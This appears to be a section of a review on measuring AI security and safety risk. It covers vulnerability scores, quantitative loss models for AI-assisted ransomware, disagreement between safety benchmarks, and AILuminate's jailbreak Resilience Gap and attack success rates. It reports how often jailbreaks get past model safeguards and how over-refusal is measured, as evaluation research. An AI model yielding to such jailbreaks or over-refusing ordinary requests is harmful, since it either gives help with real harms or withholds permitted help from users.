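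A separate score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared EPSS with CVSS on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. Within six months of each flaw's comparison date, 40 had entered the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. A security team with time to examine only 5% of the flaws would have found 5 of the 40 by choosing the highest CVSS scores and 16 by choosing the highest EPSS scores. Choosing at random would have found about two, so severity does carry some information about the likelihood of exploitation.

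Much of the CVSS selection was arbitrary, because flaws tied at a score of 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Even the best possible choice among them would have found only nine. For flaws published in early 2026, selection by CVSS found 4 of 11 and selection by EPSS found 3, a difference too small to show that either is better.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They found that fewer than 20% of known exploited flaws had reached a predicted probability of 50% at any point before entering the catalogue. That test is demanding, because only about one in 1,000 of the flaws in the 2025 comparison entered the catalogue, and a well-calibrated forecast of such a rare event will seldom exceed 50%.

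OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted CVSS for AI agents. In version 0.8 of its scoring system, AIVSS, the rater gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics, such as acting without human approval, controlling powerful tools and remembering earlier sessions. The calculation is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings / 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

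The threat value is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation value is 1 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, a working demonstration exists, the agent's ratings add up to 6.5 and protection is weak. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the flaw's score from 2.1 ("low") to 7.1 ("high"). In such cases, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on repairing the flaw.

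If the rater judges the protection to be strong, the formula gives a score of at most 6.7, so even the worst flaw in the most powerful agent counts as "medium". OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their protections work.

Like the severity grades in MME-Safety, CVSS and AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so OWASP tells users not to average them. For example, a system with flaws scoring 9.5 and 2.5 has the same average, 6.0, as a system with two flaws scoring 6.0. If flaws scoring 9.5, 6.0 and 2.5 cost $5 million, $50,000 and $1,000 respectively, the first system is far worse. If the most severe flaw costs only $60,000 and the other losses stay the same, the second system is worse. Both sets of losses are consistent with the scores. The AIVSS formula has the same problem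 because it adds and multiplies CVSS scores, so the decimals in its results deserve little weight.

A CVSS score of 9.8 does not mean a 98% chance of attack. Martinuz and Ceravolo selected 1,919 flaws by CVSS score, and only 0.26% of them entered the catalogue in the follow-up period.

### One attack, from benchmark to loss

A scenario model estimates the likelihood and the loss separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general method from the research organization SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has the same form:

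expected annual loss = criminal groups × attacks per group × chance of success × loss per successful attack

In one scenario, groups of about ten criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in a public web application, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The estimate without AI is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

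The figure of 200 attacks per group is a compromise between three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. To succeed, an attack must get through nine steps, including spreading through the company's network (a 65% chance) and completing the encryption (80%). The chance of getting through all nine is 6.4%, equivalent to about 74% for each step. The loss consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay, and they pay about $550,000 on average.

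Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain level. They used BountyBench for the chance of breaking in, for example, and Cybench for the recovery cost because it includes tasks on encryption. Some of these links are weak. They also used Cybench for the size of the ransom, but they acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

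The table shows some of the results for the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for an AI that solves every task. The estimates come from a language model simulating five experts. The figures are the most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
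| Attacks per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of breaking in | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Total annual loss | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The $103 million and the $102 million without AI were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution from 100,000 simulations. The two methods can give different results even with the same inputs. The table's two columns are comparable, and the most likely loss nearly doubles from the first to the second, though the ranges overlap almost entirely.

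In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated average loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the original estimates. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

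The models leave out improvements in defence, which would reduce the losses, and assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting past a product's safeguards. Tests of attack costs could help estimate this factor.

### Financial loss models

Companies often want to compare a risk with the price of preventing it. One common method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which in simplified form is:

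expected annual loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose a bank's AI agent encounters 500 prompt injections a year and follows 4% of them, and the bank loses $5,000 each time it does. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a filter that halves the 4% is worth up to $50,000 a year. The 4% comes from a test of the application, while the other two numbers have to come from the bank's own records.

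The calculation holds the number of attempts constant, but attackers who find that injections work will probably send more. It also counts only losses to the bank. An image-generation company could use the same method and record no loss when a customer makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, unless the victim sues or a regulator imposes a fine.

Rare disasters are another problem. Analysts usually estimate a minimum, a most likely and a maximum loss, then fit a distribution to them. With the PERT distribution, which Murray and colleagues use for quantities such as losses, the average is:

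average = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

If the three values are $0.1 million, $1 million and $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. Raising the maximum to $100 million raises the average to about $17 million, although a typical attack has not changed. *Estimating Cyber Loss Magnitude*, by the security company mnemonic, warns that a maximum of $100 million gives too much weight to very rare events. But the same article lists an actual loss of $2.9 billion, from the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US health payments company.

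Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately. For example, a company could add a 1% annual chance of a $100 million loss to its ordinary estimate, which would raise its average annual loss by $1 million. It could also report the chance of losing more than it can afford, which may matter more to its managers than the average.

### How errors combine

Multiplying uncertain estimates produces an even more uncertain result. Suppose four estimates are each accurate to within a factor of three either way. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of estimates. The combined error of four estimates is therefore twice that of one on this scale, so the product is accurate to within a factor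 of 3², or nine.

If the errors tend to go in the same direction, less of the error cancels. With a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors, the product is known to within a factor of:

3^√(4 + 12ρ)

The table applies this to an estimate of $100 million.

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty either way | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | factor of 9 | $11m to $900m |
| 0.5 | factor of 32 | $3m to $3.2bn |
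| 1 (all in the same direction) | factor of 81 | $1.2m to $8.1bn |

When one belief affects several estimates, their errors are likely to be correlated. An expert who overrates AI's hacking skill will probably overestimate how many criminal groups there are, how many attacks they make and how likely those attacks are to succeed. To preserve these correlations, Murray and colleagues take all the factors in each simulation from the same expert. Small errors also compound within the chance of success. If each of the nine steps in the ransomware scenario were 10% more likely to succeed than the researchers thought, the overall chance would be 15% instead of 6.4%.

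Errors can also offset each other. One of the three calculations of attacks per group divided the number of successful attacks by the chance of success. If the estimate of that chance was too low, the estimated number of attacks would be too high, but the product of the two would still be about right.

Comparisons between options are often more certain than estimates of total harm. If a safeguard halves the chance that an attack succeeds and changes nothing else, it halves the expected loss, whether a successful attack would cost $10 million or $1 billion.

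### Asking experts

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors in the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. For each factor and each level of AI skill, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert made about 50 such sets of estimates. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers privately. The researchers turned each expert's answers into distributions and sampled equally from all nine experts, so the final range reflects their disagreements.

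The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder. Experts whose guesses were further from the group's didn't consistently give wider ranges, as the correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI skill.

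Because the process takes weeks or months, the researchers used the simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total loss could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The language model also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, even though its instructions said that the AI could do all the easier tasks too.

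Agreement between people and a language model wouldn't show that either was right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of these factors. They checked their estimate for ransomware attacks made without AI against real payments. Scaled up to about 3,000 criminals, the estimate implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with the $813 million that the research company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The comparison makes the ransom figure plausible, but it doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the loss, or the effect of AI.

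Experts can also estimate the final outcome directly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025 about worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They considered a scenario in which AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite methods of attack becomes widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the uncertainty high. The probability of the scenario itself also has to be estimated, and the presence or absence of such a worm in a single year would be weak evidence of whether the estimates were right.

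EPSS is easier to check because it makes predictions about thousands of flaws, some of which attackers soon exploit. Researchers could test expert estimates in a similar way by asking about common crimes, such as invoice fraud, and comparing the answers with the next year's records.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues argue for estimating risk in numbers because many AI companies now use thresholds instead. If an AI model reaches a certain score on a test of a dangerous skill, the company adds certain safeguards, but nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. The assumptions in a numerical risk model are explicit, so an expert who thinks that 200 attacks a year is too high can change that number and see the effect. Regulators could also set limits on expected harm.

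*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why even thresholds are hard to set. Attackers' and defenders' abilities keep changing, and the same AI skill can help someone exploit a flaw or repair it. These difficulties are even greater for a risk model that requires a number for every factor. Murray and colleagues accept that they will have to keep revising their models as criminals adapt.

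The most obvious objection is false precision, since a single figure such as $103 million looks far more certain than a range from $9 million to $1.75 billion. Murray and colleagues agree that nobody should base decisions on their exact numbers yet. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the team compares its work to WASH-1400, an early study of nuclear accident risks. The team expects imperfect first estimates to improve as people dispute them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also points out that the US nuclear regulator successfully uses expert estimates.

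A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts the comparison with nuclear power and suspects that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than multiplying their answers about each step. The commenter still wants experts to explain their predictions, perhaps with explicit models, so that the predictions are easier to audit. The doubt about the comparison seems justified, because criminals, unlike faulty valves, adapt when a weakness is fixed. A test on common crimes could also help to show whether direct estimates are more accurate, which is still an open question.

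Some harms have no obvious price. Murray and colleagues mention psychological and physical harm and loss of life, but measure everything in dollars for simplicity. This works fairly well for ransomware and badly for fake nude pictures. Suppose one safeguard would prevent $1 million of fraud and another, at the same cost, would protect 100 people from having such pictures made of them. The second is the better choice only if protecting each person is worth more than $10,000. Decision-makers can then see exactly which judgement they have to make, although the figure doesn't settle what the harm is worth.

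## Do the measures agree, and which are standard?

Two tests of the same risk should rank models in roughly the same order. Checking whether they do is a useful way to judge the tests, because it doesn't require knowing the true level of risk. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this check using 53 language models and 56 text benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 39 are meant to measure some aspect of safety and 17 a capability such as reasoning.

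### Comparing the rankings

Desai and colleagues first recorded what each benchmark is said to measure and grouped similar descriptions under one label. For example, they labelled both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as tests of "safety detection". This produced seven safety concepts and four capability concepts.

They then ran every model on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark and dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four of these, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, scores depended largely on whether a model gave its answer in the expected format. One of those four required one-word answers, but the right answer to 52 of its questions had two words, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

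For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation. When no models are tied, this is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark. If they rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If they rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

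Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with each other, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks of other capabilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less consistently. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative, so a model's rank on one refusal test might not help predict its rank on another.

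In a second analysis, the researchers tried to predict models' answers to individual questions in each pair of benchmarks, first from one underlying score per model and then from two, one for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, using two scores should improve the predictions only a little. The table shows how much the predictions improved, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

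| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the improvements are small, but separate scores helped nearly three times as much for safety concepts as for capabilities. The last row suggests that the benchmarks work as intended. Researchers designed over-refusal tests to catch a fault that refusal tests miss, and models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, as Cheng and colleagues also found for image generators.

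Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is badly made, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions. One model might refuse to help with weapons but write insults on request, and another might do the opposite. Two refusal tests with different mixes of prompts would rank them differently, and both rankings would be correct. The correlations can't show whether tests disagree for this reason or because they are faulty. In either case, a buyer who cares about weapons can't rely on a general "refusal" score.

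### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) contains questions about ambiguous situations. For example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

To find out which fault the accuracy score reflects, Desai and colleagues calculated:

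shift = average correlation with reasoning benchmarks − average correlation with other bias benchmarks

The analysis used only the strength of each correlation, not its sign. BBQ accuracy shifted towards reasoning by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), meaning that it tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other measures of bias. Another fairness test, in which models predict people's incomes, shifted towards general knowledge by 0.14. A test of over-refusal still clearly tracked its own concept most closely, so the method doesn't move every test to a different concept.

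BBQ accuracy might track overall skill rather than reasoning in particular, because good models tend to do well on many benchmarks at once and the analysis doesn't remove this general ability. That would still be a problem for a test of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a model that merely reasons better could seem less prejudiced.

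How a benchmark is scored also affects agreement. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (0.275 compared with 0.138 in a regression). When the researchers grouped scoring formats only by whether a language model did the scoring, measuring the same concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Two tests with similar judges may therefore agree partly because the judges tend to score answers in the same way.

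These patterns held for models released before and after October 2024. The study covered only single-turn text benchmarks with automated scoring. No comparison on this scale exists for tests of image generators or code security, so we don't know whether those tests agree any better.

### What a single exchange leaves out

Most safety tests send a model one message and judge one answer. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on such isolated exchanges and 81% tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers. A single-exchange test can't detect a user who obtains dangerous instructions piece by piece over ten messages.

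A fixed correction wouldn't turn attack success rates for single messages into rates for longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, found that the two rates differed by about 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by about 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A ranking of models based on single messages could therefore be badly wrong for conversations.

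Rankings can also change between layers. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. They describe the estimate as illustrative because it relies on rough guesses about how often teenagers seek this kind of advice. Since the estimate also depends on how many teenagers use each product, the failure rate is more useful to a parent choosing between the two.

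### AILuminate

If tests disagree, one solution is for everyone to use the same one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described safety evaluations as "largely not standardized". It cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to evaluate leading models. To address this, the team ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks. One of the five was BBQ, which shows that agreeing on a test doesn't make it valid.

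The most developed attempt at a standard is AILuminate, from the industry and university consortium MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version, which tests general-purpose chatbots for 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, privacy, hate, and bad medical or financial advice. Some prompts imitate a naive user and others a knowledgeable one.

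For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts that anyone can use and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. Hiding the second set makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. A group of language models trained for the task judges the responses, and people check a small sample. The tested system then gets one of five grades, most of which depend on how it compares with a reference system. The last column below assumes that the reference system gives unsafe answers 4% of the time.

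| Grade | Unsafe answers | If the reference rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 12% |

Relative grades are easy to understand, but a system's grade can change even if the system stays the same. If MLCommons replaced the reference with one that fails 2% of the time, a chatbot with a 5% failure rate would drop from Good to Fair. A grade of Good also means only that a chatbot is about as safe as its competitors, which may not be safe enough for use in a hospital.

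Even a perfectly safe chatbot would miss the top grade, "Excellent", if the judges wrongly flagged just 0.2% of its answers. No system earned that grade in the first full version, and the grades alone don't show whether the systems or the judges were responsible.

AILuminate also tests only single exchanges. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety and that the results apply only to particular hazards and uses.

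### The Resilience Gap

In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft jailbreak test based on AILuminate. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, summarize its result in one number:

Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

For text, they sent 1,200 prompts to 39 open-weight systems, which they did not name, and then sent versions of the prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. For images with text, they tested five systems on 400 image-text pairs, such as a picture of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?". The table gives the results overall and for four of the hazard categories.

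| | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text, all hazards** | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| **Image and text, all hazards** | 83.3% | 58.0% | 25.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 93.3% | 63.4% | 29.9 |
| Violent crimes | 74.0% | 60.4% | 13.6 |

Under attack, 35 of the 39 text systems fell by at least one grade, and none was graded above Good. Three of the five image-and-text systems also fell by a grade, but one had a slightly higher safe rate under attack.

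A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a safer system, because a system that already fails often has less room to get worse. If attacks lower one system's safe rate from 95% to 80% and another's from 60% to 55%, the first has a gap of 15 points and the second a gap of 5, but the first is still much safer under attack.

The same thing happened in the real results. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 text hazards, yet it had the lowest safe rate both with and without attacks. With images, suicide and self-harm had the largest gap of the five hazards but the highest safe rate under attack. Dividing the unsafe rate under attack by the unsafe rate without attacks would make the problem worse, because the first invented system's unsafe rate quadruples while the second's rises by an eighth. The gap therefore needs to be reported together with the safe rates with and without attacks.

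The overall gaps of 20 and 25 points also don't show that images make models easier to attack, because the two tests used different systems, prompts and hazards. The test with images used only two kinds of attack, and one of them worked every time on one system and never on another.

The choice of attacks matters for text too, because the score gives each technique equal weight. If one technique succeeds 90% of the time and nine others never work, the average success rate is 9%, even though an attacker who knows the best technique would usually succeed. Adding more attacks that never work would lower the average further without making the system any safer.

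Errors by the judge could account for much of the gap in the text test. In a check on attack prompts, the judge missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If it made errors at these rates throughout the attack phase, the true unsafe rate would be about 19%, compared with the measured 39.9%. That is close to the 20.1% measured without attacks, so the true gap could be near zero.

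But the judge must have wrongly flagged less than 29.7% of safe answers to ordinary prompts. At that rate, even perfectly safe systems would have had an unsafe rate well above 20.1%. We can't calculate the true gap without separate error rates for the two phases. MLCommons says the draft's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

Version 1.0, which MLCommons had planned for early 2026, has since appeared. In February, MLCommons published an intermediate version, 0.7, which classifies attacks by how they work. Earlier classifications often grouped attacks by their results. MLCommons (2026) explains that organizations therefore tested different sets of attacks and could not easily justify their coverage to auditors.

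In the version 1.0 results from Maple and colleagues, the Resilience Gap for text prompts was about 7.6 points, much smaller than in the draft. The systems, prompts and judges had also changed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models had become more resilient. A change in the gap over time is meaningful only if the test stays the same.

### What official standards cover

Official standards mostly concern how an organization manages its testing. ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, requires an organization to set objectives for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct problems. Goel and colleagues explain that a company could use their benchmark for this by setting a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard, repeating the test whenever the model changes, and keeping the logs for auditors. But each company chooses its own maximum, so two companies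 could both meet the standard with very different levels of safety.

The same bodies published a technical specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, in 2025. A planned update to their standard vocabulary, which Goel and colleagues quote, also defines jailbreaking and says that jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely". A shared definition makes results easier to discuss but doesn't determine which prompts to use or how to score the answers.

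In the United States, NIST has a voluntary risk management framework for organizations to use in identifying, measuring and managing risks, and in assigning responsibility for doing so. It has no pass mark. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on how to choose and run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results. In its ARIA pilot, NIST tried out a way of testing whole applications, including with users, but it tested only a handful of applications.

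NIST has also helped to create individual tests. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that Scale AI developed with input from a NIST centre and other government experts. It tests how models respond to chemistry questions whose answers could support either legitimate research or harm. Government involvement may make developers more likely to use the benchmark, but it covers only chemistry.

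The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't name any, and the accompanying 2025 code of practice leaves developers largely free to choose their methods. European standards bodies have been drafting more detailed standards for the Act, but mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, so many risks still lack the standardized tests the law requires.

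Some industry groups have proposed standards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* includes a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", a list of defences that leading developers already use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The list could standardize protections and the ratings could standardize descriptions of severity, but neither provides a method for estimating how often a system fails.

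Even organizations that measure the strength of the same kind of safeguard use different units. MLCommons reports a gap in percentage points, and FAR.AI reports an attacker's costs in dollars. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success with Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with GPT-6.2 Astra.

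If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 18 attempts for Gemini and 71 for GPT. Multiplying these numbers by the price of an attempt wouldn't give FAR.AI's figure, because FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most requests in a subject, and a single successful attempt may not lead to one.

### Where common standards are missing

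The table summarizes the usual measures for image generators, code generators and vision-language models. A common standard here means a shared test and scoring rule that would let different organizations compare their results.

| System and layer | Usual measure | Unit | Common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image: model** | Unsafe pictures from risky prompts | Share of pictures or of prompts | None; MLCommons plans one |
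| **Image: application** | Unsafe pictures shown despite safeguards; harmless requests blocked | Share of cases | None |
| **Image: user** | Abusive pictures in circulation; fakes that people recognize | Pictures, reports or accuracy | None |
| **Code: model** | Code that works and is secure | Share of tasks | None for the test; CWE for naming flaws |
| **Code: application** | Hidden instructions that an agent carries out | Share of attempts or of tasks | None; MLCommons is working on agents |
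| **Code: user** | Insecure code that people accept or release | Difference from a control group, or number of flaws | None for the test; CVSS for rating severity |
| **Vision-language: model** | Unsafe answers to pictures with text | Share of answers | Draft only |
| **Vision-language: application** | Unsafe inputs that filters catch; hidden instructions followed | Share of inputs or of tasks | None |
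| **Vision-language: user** | Rarely measured | None in general use | None |

Vision-language models are closest to having a standard, because the jailbreak draft includes a test for them. That test covers five hazard categories, compared with 12 for text. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts with pictures, in languages such as Hindi, Malay and Korean. Native speakers check the prompts, since a picture that is harmless in one country may be offensive in another. This should make the test more relevant in each country, but a difference between two countries' scores could then come from the prompts.

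MLCommons lists text-to-image attacks among its future plans. A standard for image generators would have to set how many images to generate from each prompt, since this number alone can change which of two systems looks safer. It would also need a lawful way to test for sexual images of children, which most testers can't legally produce.

Code security has common names for flaws and a common severity scale, but its measurement is only partly standardized. Two testers may agree that a program contains command injection and that the flaw rates 9.8 for severity, yet their overall results aren't comparable if their test tasks differ greatly in difficulty. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* mentions work on a reliability standard for agents, which could cover some of the risks of coding agents.

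Tests at the application layer are hard to standardize because products differ so much. A common way of reporting results would be more practical than a common set of prompts. Testers could report the number of attempts, the judge's false positive and false negative rates, and the share of harmless requests that the product blocked. Readers could then at least see why two results differ, even if the prompts were different.

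At the user layer, a standard would have to specify people and circumstances as well as prompts. The large randomized studies of medical advice and political persuasion used text chatbots. A similar study of vision-language models could ask people to photograph household products and then decide, with or without the model's help, whether the products are safe to mix. The results would probably depend on how well people took the photos, which tests with prepared pictures can't measure.

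### Would one score make sense?

A single score appeals to people who have to choose a model quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a safety index for language models that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common jailbreak techniques. Models score higher for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

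Averaging a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless ones can hide important differences. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 61% of harmless ones, while another scores 80% on both. Both average 80%, but the first would frustrate a pharmacist with ordinary questions about overdoses, and the second would help with a fifth of harmful requests.

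Weak correlations don't by themselves rule out a combined score. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up points for five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. The signs need not rise and fall together, but the total is useful because they all help doctors decide whether the baby needs immediate medical attention.

A single score for pictures, code and multimodal answers would rarely help with any one decision. A company that only wants illustrations doesn't need to know how often a product writes insecure code. Even for a company that uses both, the score depends on how much weight each gets. In this invented example, the combined failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how much the company uses each kind of output.

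| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures | 2% | 10% |
| Insecure programs | 20% | 10% |
| Combined, half pictures and half code | 11% | 10% |
| Combined, nine tenths pictures | 3.8% | 10% |

Product B is slightly better for the first company and much worse for the second. The calculation also treats an unsafe picture and an insecure program as equally harmful, though nobody has shown that they are.

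Expected harm could provide a common unit. Yu and colleagues give an example for copyright, using an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, on a medium-sized platform with about 3.6 million queries a year. They multiply the model's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%) by the share of queries that resemble relevant attacks (1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries, and the average damages ($31,591):

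0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

The researchers present this figure, roughly $10,000, only as an order of magnitude. A similar calculation for insecure code could use the same unit, so the two results could be added. But only the first factor comes from a safety benchmark. For code, the remaining factors would include how often people release a flawed program and how often attackers find the flaw, and neither has a standard measure.
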